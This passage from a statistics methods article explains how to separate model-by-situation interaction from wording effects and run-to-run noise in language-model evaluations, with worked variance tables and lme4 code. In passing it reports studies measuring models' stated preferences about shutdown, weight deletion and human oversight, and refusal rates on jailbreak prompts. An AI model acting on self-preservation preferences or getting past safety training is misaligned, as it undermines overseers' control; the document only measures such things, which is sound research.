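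Some interactions appear on both scales. In the earlier table, Model A refuses the lock-picking request more often than the joke, and Model B does the reverse. A change of scale that preserves the order of the probabilities cannot remove such a crossover, but it can change the size of the variance component.

Probabilities are better for questions about consequences. A company that wants to know how many more customers will be refused needs the 23 and 7 per hundred. The logit scale is more useful for asking whether models with very different overall rates react in the same way. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, and the study compares conditions by odds ratios, which don't depend on how much a model refuses overall. When the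 user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled. If they doubled exactly for the models at both extremes, the rates would rise from 1.0% to 2.0% and from 35.1% to 52%. An analysis of probabilities would show a large interaction between model and type of user, mostly because the models started from different refusal rates.

(Martorell and colleagues sent each request once. Hundreds of requests per condition let them estimate how each model reacts to AI users in general, but not how consistently it treats any single request.)

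On the logit scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%, so differences among very rare behaviours can dominate the interaction. That may suit a study of dangerous behaviour, but it would be odd in a study of customer service. A researcher can also fit the logistic model, convert each cell's estimate back into a probability and calculate the interaction from those probabilities. If the scales lead to different conclusions, she should report both.

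### Cells at 0 or 1 and rare behaviours

When a model refuses in ten runs out of ten, the observed proportion is 1 and its logit is infinite. The model may not always refuse, though, since one that refuses 95% of the time has a 60% chance of producing ten refusals in a row. The logistic mixed model deals with this by pulling the cell's estimate towards what the other cells predict. The subtraction formula estimates zero noise for such a cell, which is too low if the true probability is 0.95. It overestimates the noise in cells with mixed results, however, so the average is correct.

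If nearly all cells are at 0 or 1, the logistic model can produce enormous variance estimates or fail. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that a logistic mixed model "cannot be estimated" for its repeated coding runs, so it fits an ordinary linear mixed model to the zeros and ones instead. The linear model is a sensible fallback for estimating the interaction if every cell has the same number of runs, though its intervals are less trustworthy.

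If every model refuses a request in every run, no statistical method can show whether some were closer to agreeing than others, because their data are identical. Testing a milder request would be more informative than running the same one again.

Rare behaviours have a similar problem, though here more runs do help. If a model lies once in a thousand runs, ten runs have a 99% chance of containing no lies, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After $n$ runs without a lie, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. Comparing cells is even harder, because a researcher needs about 2,300 runs in each cell to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 1% and 2%.

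Raw proportions are especially misleading when a few runs are used to predict the results of many. If a model succeeds in ten runs out of ten, the raw proportion implies that it will certainly succeed in the next sixty. But if its true success rate is 95%, the chance of sixty successes in a row is under 5%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured this error on mathematics and science problems. They used ten runs per problem to estimate the chance of sixty successes in a row, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Estimates from raw proportions were wrong by 12.0 percentage points on average. Fitting a flexible curve, a mixture of beta distributions, to the spread of success rates across problems reduced the error to 4.9 points.

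For shorter streaks, Tironi and colleagues recommend counting directly, by extending the 42-out-of-90 calculation from pairs of runs to larger groups. This requires at least as many runs as the streak is long. For streaks longer than the number of runs, the answer depends on the fitted curve, and if a failure never occurred, the data provide very little evidence about which curve is right.

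## Several wordings for each situation

Suppose Model A rates its anxiety 0.9 points higher on the funeral prompt than the averages predict, and the difference holds over two hundred runs. Chance can't explain that, but every run used the same text, which began "Your great-aunt has passed away." Model A may be unusually anxious about funerals, or it may react unusually to the phrase "passed away" and answer like any other model when the prompt says "died". Another two hundred runs would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

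A wording is one particular text that presents a situation. If every situation has only one, the estimator for the interaction returns, on average,

$$\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_R$$

where $\sigma^2_I$ is the variance of the interaction between models and situations, and $\sigma^2_R$ is the variance of the models' particular reactions to wordings. The number of runs doesn't appear in this sum. In the example with four models and six situations, suppose that only 0.05 of the 0.15 is interaction and the other 0.10 is reaction to wording. The researcher will get 0.15 on average with five runs per cell, and 0.15 with five hundred. This is Brennan's "problem of one" again, with a single wording in place of the single essay prompt. (In Shavelson's science tasks, a single occasion caused the same kind of trouble.)

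Wording can affect a model's answers more than random sampling does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how often two answers to a test question differ in correctness. For Qwen-3 8B, a small open-weight model, on the TruthfulQA benchmark, the rate was 6.6% when both answers were to the same wording and 17.2% when they were to different wordings. When answers are scored 0 or 1, the noise variance is half the disagreement rate within a wording, which is 0.033 here. Differences between wordings add another (0.172 − 0.066)/2 = 0.053. Answers disagreed more across wordings than within a wording in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. In the twelfth, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for any difference. Since each comparison involves only one model, the 0.053 includes both the effect of wordings that would be harder for every model and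 this model's particular reactions to the wordings.

*AlienBench* (2026) scores the structural novelty of models' responses to a prompt about an alien creature. It compared six wordings of the prompt across several models, with ten runs of each. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 on the usual prompt and 7.97 on one rewording. No other model moved as far from its usual score on average. Few of the 15 pairs of wordings met the benchmark's criterion for correlated scores across models, although noise from having only ten runs may be part of the reason.

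*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI model scored the same 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but identical scores would produce that result however good or bad the scoring was. The study therefore varied the phrasing of the scoring instructions instead of repeating the same ones.

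### Stimuli treated as fixed

Psychologists who study language have known about a version of this problem for decades. Suppose an experimenter finds that people read twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. With enough readers the difference will be highly significant, but the nouns may have been more common words. Testing more readers can't rule this out, because they all read the same forty words. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised analyses that treat the readers as a sample but the words as fixed, as if no other nouns or verbs existed. This mistake became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

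Wolsiefer explains that the results of implicit attitude tests therefore apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind and found that, in extreme cases, two common tests produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. A test with an intended rate of 5% would then produce false positives at least half the time.

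Judd, Westfall and Kenny's *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) argues that social psychologists had mostly ignored such warnings. For example, a study may show participants photographs of a few Black and white people and draw conclusions about responses to the two groups, but different photographs might have given different results. The paper recommends mixed models that treat both participants and stimuli as random factors, and it uses several well-known data sets to show the bias that results from leaving either one out.

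Reruns of a language model can make the fallacy worse. Suppose models differ only in their reactions to wording, so that the whole 0.15 is $\sigma^2_R$ and the true interaction is zero. With one wording per situation and five runs per cell, the F test from the four-by-six design would show a significant interaction in about 69% of studies, and with fifty runs per cell, in practically all of them. The test correctly detects a recurring effect, but that effect is a response to the wording rather than to the situation.

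Haase and colleagues apply the idea of the fixed-effect fallacy to studies that treat one response as representative of a prompt. They solve that problem by running each prompt a hundred times, but a researcher who treats one prompt as representative of a situation still makes the same kind of mistake.

The choice of text can also change what a study measures. Wells and Windschitl's *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) emphasises that a failure to sample stimuli threatens construct validity, which means the study may not measure what its author thinks it does. If the only funeral prompt mentions that the family can't pay for the coffin, a model's high rating may be a response to the family's lack of money rather than to the funeral.

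### Wordings nested in situations

The remedy is to write several wordings for each situation and run every model several times on each of them. Models are then crossed with situations, wordings are nested in situations (a sentence about a great-aunt's funeral can't also present a first date), and runs are nested in cells. The model of a score becomes

$$y_{pswr} = m + P_p + S_s + I_{ps} + W_{w(s)} + R_{pw(s)} + e_{pswr}$$

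where $w(s)$ means wording $w$ of situation $s$. The wording effect, $W_{w(s)}$, is how far a wording raises or lowers the scores of all models compared with other wordings of the same situation. The reaction, $R_{pw(s)}$, is how far it does so for one model in particular. The interaction, $I_{ps}$, is now only what recurs across the wordings.

Let there be $a$ models, $b$ situations, $c$ wordings per situation and $n$ runs of each. For the example, take variances of 0.05 for models, 0.15 for situations, 0.05 for wordings, 0.05 for the interaction, 0.10 for reactions to wording and 0.60 for noise. With four models, six situations, five wordings and two runs, the expected mean squares are:

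| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $a-1 = 3$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_R + cn\sigma^2_I + bcn\sigma^2_P$ | 4.30 |
| Situation | $b-1 = 5$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_R + cn\sigma^2_I + an\sigma^2_W + acn\sigma^2_S$ | 7.70 |
| Wording within situation | $b(c-1) = 24$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_R + an\sigma^2_W$ | 1.20 |
| Model × situation | $(a-1)(b-1) = 15$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_R + cn\sigma^2_I$ | 1.30 |
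| Model × wording within situation | $(a-1)b(c-1) = 72$ | $\sigma^2_e + n\sigma^2_R$ | 0.80 |
| Runs within cells | $abc(n-1) = 120$ | $\sigma^2_e$ | 0.60 |

The two variances that one wording would have left mixed now have their own estimators:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_I = \frac{MS_I - MS_R}{cn}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2_R = \frac{MS_R - MS_e}{n}$$

These give (1.30 − 0.80)/10 = 0.05 and (0.80 − 0.60)/2 = 0.10. The test of the interaction also needs a new denominator, the 0.80 for reactions to wording. Dividing 1.30 by it gives F = 1.63, below the 1.81 needed for significance with 15 and 72 degrees of freedom. Dividing by the 0.60 for runs would commit Clark's fallacy and give F = 2.17, above the 1.75 needed with 15 and 120.

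In lme4, the formula gains two terms:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | situation) + (1 | model:situation) +
       (1 | situation:wording) + (1 | model:situation:wording), data = runs)
```

If the researcher numbers the wordings 1 to 5 within each situation, `(1 | wording)` makes lme4 treat wording 3 of the funeral and wording 3 of the speech as the same wording. Writing `situation:wording` instead of `wording` keeps them separate.

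The table also shows that separating the interaction from everything else doesn't require reruns. With one run of each wording, the row for runs disappears, and the row above it combines noise with reactions to wording. The estimate of the interaction subtracts that whole row, so it still comes out at 0.05 on average. Running one wording five times takes the same number of runs as running five wordings once, but would give an estimate of 0.15. Without reruns, however, the researcher can't tell how much of the remainder is noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) has this limitation. It nests altered versions of each test question within the question and runs each version once, so it describes its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. A study needs reruns as well to find that split, or to learn anything about one model's response to one wording.

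*Talked Out of the Truth* used four wordings for each way of pressuring a model to change its answer. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the standard deviation between wordings of the same kind (4.4 times in variance), so the differences between kinds of pressure were clearly not just due to phrasing. This comparison concerns average effects, though, and a wording with a typical average effect can still affect one model strongly.

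Some situations need more wordings than others. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested five rules for simulated participants and registered 26 wordings of each. It estimated the uncertainty from wording by dividing the standard deviation of the wordings' effects by the square root of the number of wordings. With all 26 wordings, all five rules met the study's target for precision, but the number needed varied by rule.

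### The same formats in every situation

Some features of a prompt can appear in every situation. A researcher can put the rating scale before or after the description, ask for a number or a letter, or write in the first or third person. Such formats are crossed with situations, and the model of a score has a different set of terms:

$$y_{psfr} = m + P_p + S_s + F_f + I_{ps} + (PF)_{pf} + (SF)_{sf} + (PSF)_{psf} + e_{psfr}$$

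The advantage is the term $(PF)_{pf}$, a model's general reaction to a format, such as giving higher ratings whenever the scale comes first. The three-way term, $(PSF)_{psf}$, is a reaction to that format in one situation only. A nested design can't distinguish the two because no wording appears in more than one situation. The lme4 formula is:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | situation) + (1 | format) +
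       (1 | model:situation) + (1 | model:format) + (1 | situation:format) +
       (1 | model:situation:format), data = runs)
```

Analysing crossed data with the nested formula makes the interaction look too small. A model's general reaction to a format affects all situations equally, so it adds nothing to the model-by-situation mean square. But the nested formula includes this reaction in the wording variance it subtracts. The estimate is then too low by the model-by-format variance divided by the number of formats. With a model-by-format variance of 0.10 and five formats, the estimate is 0.02 too low, a large error if the interaction variance is 0.05.

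Crossed formats have a weakness of their own. If all five formats contain the same two sentences about the great-aunt, the models' reactions to those two sentences remain in the interaction. This table compares the designs, using the variances from the example:

| Design | What it separates | What stays mixed | Average estimate of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | Model and situation averages | Interaction, reaction to wording and noise | 0.75 |
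| One wording, several runs | Noise | Interaction and reaction to wording | 0.15 |
| Several wordings, one run of each | Interaction | Reaction to wording and noise | 0.05 |
| Several wordings, several runs of each | Interaction, reaction to wording, and noise | A model's reaction to a general style and to one particular text | 0.05 |
| Same formats in every situation, several runs | Interaction, general reaction to a format, reaction to it in one situation, and noise | Interaction and reaction to any text the formats share | 0.05 to 0.15 |

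When a design uses only one wording for each situation, the situation averages also include the average effect of that wording. A study can combine the last two designs by writing several descriptions of each situation and presenting every description in the same few formats.

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* crosses prompt variants with items and treats them as a random facet, because its conclusions are meant to hold for prompts that someone else might have written. It treats temperature and the choice of AI model as fixed, since researchers usually choose these deliberately. The lme4 terms include `(1 | item)`, `(1 | prompt_variant)` and `(1 | item:model)`, where `(1 | item:model)` is the interaction between model and situation. A model's reaction to one variant of one item goes into a general error term for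 the cell, so a researcher who wants to know the size of that reaction has to add a separate term for it.

Messing also shows that a confidence interval that ignores wording can be too narrow. Three AI models, each using five prompt variants, judged 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. With 100 pairs, a 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts about as often as it should. With 2,000 pairs, it did so only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

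In two other applications, the choice of prompt contributed little to the variance of a benchmark's average score. It accounted for less than 0.5% on a safety benchmark, where disagreement between judges mattered far more, and all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% on a test of general knowledge. A model's odd reaction to one phrasing of one question almost vanishes in an average over 141 items, but a study of interactions examines individual cells, where the reaction remains at full size.

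### Hung's five instruments

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) is probably the most thorough application of a crossed design to AI models so far. It comes from research on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. Researchers in this field infer models' preferences from their answers to prompts. Some report coherent preferences, and others find hardly any. The studies used different models, outcomes and ways of asking, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflicting findings.

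Hung held the models and outcomes constant and varied the way of asking. There were 15 outcomes, including shutdown, the loss of memory between conversations, and human oversight. Hung put them to eight models through five instruments, each a prompt format with its own scoring method:

- a forced choice between two described states of the world
- a ramp that offers points at a rising cost, described in numbers, and records where the model stops collecting
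- the same kind of ramp with the cost described in words
- a direct request for the rate at which one outcome trades against another
- a request to predict a choice the model is about to make

Each combination had five runs, for 11,400 scored calls in all. Hung ran every combination once before repeating any, which protects against drift.

The outcomes play the role of situations here, so the model-by-outcome component is the interaction. Five models had complete enough data for the analysis, and the components were:

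| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% |
| Residual, between runs | 31.1% |

Two of these components describe how a particular model's preferences differ from those of other models. The model-by-outcome component (2.7%) stays the same across instruments, while the three-way component (18.6%) changes with the instrument. So 87.6% of the model-specific signal (calculated from unrounded figures) depends on how the researcher asks. With a single instrument, both components would have appeared as one interaction, which would have recurred in reruns.

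Hung checked whether the method alone could produce such a figure by simulating 200 studies in which each model answered all five instruments from one underlying profile of preferences. The share that seemed to depend on the instrument should ideally have been zero, but it averaged 27.8% because the instruments' scoring methods differ in precision. Its 95th percentile was 36.5% and its maximum was 44.2%, both far below the 87.6% in the real data.

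For $k$ instruments and $n$ runs, the generalizability coefficient of a model's profile (the share of its variance that fresh instruments and runs would reproduce) is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{MO}}{\sigma^2_{MO} + \sigma^2_{MIO}/k + \sigma^2_e/(kn)}$$

where $MO$ stands for model by outcome and $MIO$ for model by instrument by outcome. With five instruments and five runs it was 0.348. Doubling the runs would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Even unlimited runs of the same five instruments would stop at about 0.42, and unlimited runs of one instrument at about 0.12. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

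The coefficients behind these averages differed widely between outcomes. Human oversight, analysed alone, had a coefficient of 0.894, meaning that largely the same models were more willing to accept it whichever instrument was used. The coefficient was zero for four other outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of memory.

The instruments differ in much more than wording. Choosing between two states of the world and naming an exchange rate are different tasks, and a person might also answer them inconsistently. Averaged over models, the outcome profiles from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at .99, and those from the two ramps at .86. Forced choice correlated at only .01 with the numerical ramp and at −.29 with the verbal one. Hung planned to vary the wording within instruments but used only one version of each, so the 87.6% doesn't measure the effect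 of paraphrasing. The figure of 38 instruments is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that new instruments would differ from each other as much as these five do, and two of the five are nearly duplicates.

Hung standardised the scores separately for each model and instrument because the instruments have different units. This removes the average differences between models, between instruments, and between combinations of the two, so the study can't show whether one model is generally more willing than another. Standardising also magnifies weak preferences. Gemini answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, but after standardising, its few other answers produced a profile as large as any other. The result doesn't depend on this case, because the share stayed above 81% when Hung dropped any one instrument and above 78% when he dropped any one model.

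The missing data are a bigger concern. Of the 3,000 scores in the full design, 158 were missing, all from three models, and Hung excluded all three. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored calls and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question. Hermes often exceeded the response length limit. The results therefore describe models that usually comply. Hung also did the study alone during a research sprint and made all the calls in 102 minutes, so an effect of that day would look like a lasting preference. The direction of the finding seems reliable, but the exact shares are less so.

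### Scores that are already averages

Some studies use scores that aren't random draws, so they don't need reruns to remove noise. In the earlier example of a speech rating, a researcher who can read the probabilities of 5, 6 and 7 can calculate the average of 5.9 and the noise variance from a single call. Repeating the call would show only small differences from the server's arithmetic, not whether the 5.9 reflects speeches in general or just this description of one.

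In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026), eleven open-weight models read 189 interviews and rated each participant on a depression questionnaire, under five instructions, three answer formats and two versions of the transcript. Lin computed expected scores from the probabilities of the permitted answers. Lin states that the highest-order interaction can't be separated from the residual error because each cell of this crossed design has only one score.

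Interaction and noise together made up only 1.9% of the variance. Most of that is probably real interaction, because rerunning a sample of the prompts for total scores changed the results by a median of 0.003 points on a scale from 0 to 24. More runs would add little beyond confirming this.

Here the models are the persons and the interviews are the situations. Average differences between models accounted for 30.0% of the variance, average differences between interview participants for 10.5%, and the interaction of the two for 8.1%. If Lin had used only one instruction, format and transcript version, Lin could not have separated the components that involve both model and interview, and the interaction would have appeared to account for 18% of the variance. Less than half of that 18% (45%) holds across all the conditions, about a quarter depends on the instruction, and the rest depends on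 the format or transcript.

Noise and the highest-order interaction are also mixed in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. Its scores are probabilities from Jev, a model that returns a distribution over three possible responses to a bank customer's complaint. Two AI models had rewritten each complaint in the styles of the 36 personas. Jev can score the same text differently each time, so the study scored 1,000 texts twice to measure this variation. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the distance averaged 0.021 between two scorings of the same text and 0.091 between two paraphrases in the same style.

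More runs would split only the 3.8% of the variance that combines the four-way interaction with noise. They wouldn't help explain the 39% attributed to the combination of complaint, style and rewriting model, because each combination has only one text. This component may reflect that text's phrasing, or a response to the style that differs between the two rewriting models' versions. According to the study, its design can't separate these explanations. A second rewrite of each complaint in each style by each rewriting model would make it possible to separate them.

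*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) reports the same limitation for a design that crosses lesson transcripts, rating tasks, models and prompts. Readers of such a table of components should ask whether the scores were sampled, because the residual can contain a great deal of run-to-run noise if they were, and contains little if they were expected values. Even with expected values, the noise will return when someone uses the same model in the ordinary way and gets one sampled answer. Lin calculated this noise from the answer probabilities.

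The calculation works only if the model answers immediately. A model that reasons first writes a different chain of reasoning on each run, and the probabilities of its final answer depend on that reasoning. An expected value calculated after one chain of reasoning is therefore still a single draw, so reruns are still necessary.

### When two wordings present the same situation

All of these designs assume that the researcher can tell a new wording from a new situation. Two wordings present the same situation if they give the model the same facts and task, and differ only in ways that shouldn't matter for the behaviour under study. "Your great-aunt has died" and "Your great-aunt has passed away" probably present the same situation. "Your estranged great-aunt has died" presents a new one, because estrangement could reasonably change the answer. If the researcher wants to draw conclusions about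 funerals in general, she should vary such facts too, but then the component for reactions to wording will also include reactions to different kinds of funeral.

Rewording a situation can easily add content by accident. One rewording in *AlienBench* describes the creature as having "evolved" on its planet, which may steer models towards familiar biology. In Lin's study, one instruction told models to rate as absent any symptom that the interview didn't mention. This lowered the share of participants who screened positive by a median of 27 percentage points. Lin rightly calls this instruction a change of assessment policy, and says the same of two others.

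Messing requires prompt variants to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method. One of the five variants for the general knowledge test broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models wrote longer answers to it, many of which were cut off, so Messing excluded it. A single faulty wording can greatly change the result. Marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

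The size of an effect is a poor guide to whether a rewording has changed the meaning. Lin also reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The patient and the task stayed the same, but the share screening positive moved by a median of 21 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests that erratic answers across paraphrases may mean the paraphrases have altered the question. Such answers are a good reason to reread the texts, but discarding every wording that changes the models' answers would remove any evidence that wording has an effect.

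It is better to compare the texts without looking at the scores. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* had two AI models check a sample of its rewrites for changes of fact. One flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. Both had caught at least 98% of deliberate changes, so the disagreement was about subtle cases, such as whether a claim had become less certain. GPT-4o-mini's decisions about paying compensation differed between versions 94% as often among rewrites that passed the check as among all rewrites of the same complaints, so altered facts can't explain most of the instability.

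A study can also compare the effect of rewording a situation with the effect of changing the situation itself. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured models' preferences in several deployment contexts, then repeated the measurement with an alternative wording. Preferences shifted significantly in 37% of its comparisons when the context changed and in 10% when the wording changed. The effects of context also appeared under the new wording. These results support treating the contexts as separate situations, although with only two wordings tested, the 10% is only a rough guide to the effect of other paraphrases.

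A mixed model treats the wordings as a random sample of all the ways to present a situation, which they rarely are. The methods blog Data Colada criticises earlier papers on stimulus selection for implicitly assuming that any set of stimuli is representative, and for giving too little attention to how researchers choose them. It argues for choosing stimuli so that any effect can be attributed to the hypothesised cause. For a funeral prompt, that means varying the details most likely to provide another explanation, such as money or the closeness of the relative, instead of collecting fifty paraphrases that keep those details the same.

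The writer of the paraphrases matters too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, differences between the two AI models that did the rewriting accounted for 47% of the variance within complaints. Five wordings from one writer may therefore be much more alike than five from different writers. If that writer tends to describe funerals in a particular way, the nested design will count the models' reactions to that habit as interaction. Using several writers for every situation, and recording who wrote each wording, lets the researcher add the writer to the analysis as another facet.

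## What counts as the person when the subject is an AI model

A psychologist who tests 200 people doesn't have to decide where one participant ends and the next begins, but a researcher who tests AI models does. Suppose a company's chatbot is unusually anxious about funerals on every run and in every wording. The cause could be the model's training, the company's system prompt, the character that the prompt tells the model to play, or an update from the provider. Which of these an interaction describes depends on what the researcher allowed to differ between persons:

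| The person is | What differs between persons | What the interaction describes |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Training data, method and size | Situations in which one trained model departs from the others, under the study's standard prompt and settings |
| A model with its system prompt and tools | All of that, plus instructions and software | Situations in which a whole product behaves unusually, whatever the cause |
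| A prompted persona | A written description, with the weights the same | How one model portrays different characters in different situations |
| A training run | Chance events in training, with the data and method the same | Quirks that the data and method don't determine |
| A dated version behind one product name | The provider's updates | Situations in which an update changed behaviour more than it did elsewhere |

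Whatever the researcher counts as part of the person must stay the same in every situation. For example, a system prompt that always asks for a gentle tone can belong to the person, but one that asks for it only at funerals is part of the situation.

A researcher would have to test every situation with several system prompts and decoding settings to attribute a pattern to the weights alone, and count only what recurs across them, just as with different wordings.

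The software around a model can greatly affect how its personality scores change with context. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four language models and two agent frameworks in twelve contexts, such as a workplace or a recent divorce. Both frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, ran GPT-4o-mini. On its own, GPT-4o-mini often lost about 2 points of conscientiousness when the context was a place. In the same contexts, CAMEL generally lost 4 to 6 points, and AutoGen lost nearly 20 in several of them. A researcher who defines the person by its configuration would count GPT-4o-mini and the two frameworks as three persons, but they are all one person if the model's weights define it.

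A product name does not reliably identify a single model. Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites research in which "GPT-4" performed quite differently on several tasks in March and June 2023. If a study reports only the product name, readers can't tell which version it tested.

### Runs are not participants

A person in these designs has to appear in several situations, and a fresh run appears in only one. Run 37 of the speech prompt and run 37 of the funeral prompt have nothing in common except the model. If a researcher treated the run number as the person, she would find almost no average differences between persons, and the apparent interaction would be pure noise. (A single session that contains all the situations can have a character of its own, but only because the earlier answers stay in the prompt.)

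Many runs of one model therefore measure how much that model varies, not how much models differ. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. In one data set, answers to the same questions correlated at 0.906 when they came from the same model and at 0.591 when they came from different models. Once the study subtracted each model's average error on each question, almost no correlation remained between answers from the same model. Each model's runs were independent draws around that model's own average.

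The effect on a standard error is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, the variance was 0.05 between models, 0.15 for the interaction and 0.60 for noise. Models' true averages on the funeral prompt therefore vary with a variance of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. Suppose a researcher wants to know how anxious AI models in general are about funerals, and collects 100 ratings from $a$ models with $n$ runs each. The correct standard error is

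$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20}{a} + \frac{0.60}{an}}$$

If she counts every run as a participant, she will instead divide the variance of the ratings by 100 and take the square root:

| Source of the 100 ratings | Standard error with runs as participants | Correct standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 100 runs | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 4 models, 25 runs each | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 100 models, 1 run each | 0.09 | 0.09 |

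With one model, the correct standard error is almost six times as large. The researcher couldn't calculate it from her data, because a hundred runs of one model contain no information about the 0.20. The 0.08 is still a correct standard error for that model's own average, and Zhicheng Lin's workflow allows independent sessions as the unit when a study concerns only how reliably one model responds.

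*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a formula from survey research for this loss of information. Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of ratings per cluster and $\rho$ is the share of variance that lies between clusters. Here $\rho$ is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so 25 runs per model multiply the variance by 7. The hundred ratings from four models therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 14 ratings from 14 different models.

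Counting repeated runs of one model as if they were different people is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh runs may be independent draws from one model's output without being independent in the way different people are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups responses by prompt, and treating each response as independent instead would have inflated one effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

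Authors can also report repeated runs without overstating what they show. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave a questionnaire to 25 models 30 times each, and scores from separate runs correlated at .965 or more. The paper notes that these correlations show that the same 25 models score consistently, not that its personality factors would appear in a new set of models.

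### Training runs, families and other groups

Persons often come in groups. Several training runs can share a recipe, meaning the same data and method, and several models can come from one developer. Training runs are then nested in recipes, and the person effect and the interaction each split in two:

$$P_p = G_g + T_{t(g)}, \qquad I_{ps} = (GS)_{gs} + (TS)_{t(g)s}$$

Here $(GS)_{gs}$ is a reaction to a situation that the whole group shares, and $(TS)_{t(g)s}$ is one that belongs to a single member. In lme4, this becomes:

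```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | recipe) + (1 | recipe:training_run) + (1 | situation) +
       (1 | recipe:situation) + (1 | recipe:training_run:situation), data = runs)
```

For families, `developer` and `model` replace `recipe` and `training_run`. Personas are nested in models only if each model plays its own set of characters. If every model plays the same characters, the two are crossed, and the formula needs terms for model by persona, model by situation, persona by situation, and model by persona by situation.

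Developers usually release one training run per recipe, so a study of released models can't separate the effects of the recipe from those of the run. Separating them requires repeating the recipe with a new training seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of about a billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores varied most between these runs also varied most between the last saved checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer who wants to know which benchmarks are noisy can therefore compare checkpoints, which takes less compute than training more models. However, these are total scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, and two runs with equal totals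 could still behave differently in particular situations.

Studies of behaviour have more often repeated fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five versions of each base model on each data set. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another, although some of that gap may be sampling noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used greedy decoding to avoid sampling noise, and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the error that researchers usually report.

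*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured how much cognitive biases vary across fine-tuning seeds, but used only three seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three values can easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 times the true one.

The best evidence on whole training runs comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 25 recipes with three pretraining runs each and gave every resulting model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, for 150 models in all. Each model responded 20 times to 3,212 prompts written to get past safety training. The researchers then correlated pairs of models' non-refusal rates across the prompts, and used the repeated responses to correct for run-to-run noise:

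| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These correlations are high partly because some prompts work on nearly every model, which is a situation effect. The differences between the correlations are more informative about the interaction. Sharing a recipe adds 0.032 to the correlation, and sharing a pretraining run adds another 0.173. The safety-training seed accounts for the remaining 0.016 needed to reach a perfect correlation. By this rough estimate, the individual pretraining run accounts for almost four-fifths of the interaction.

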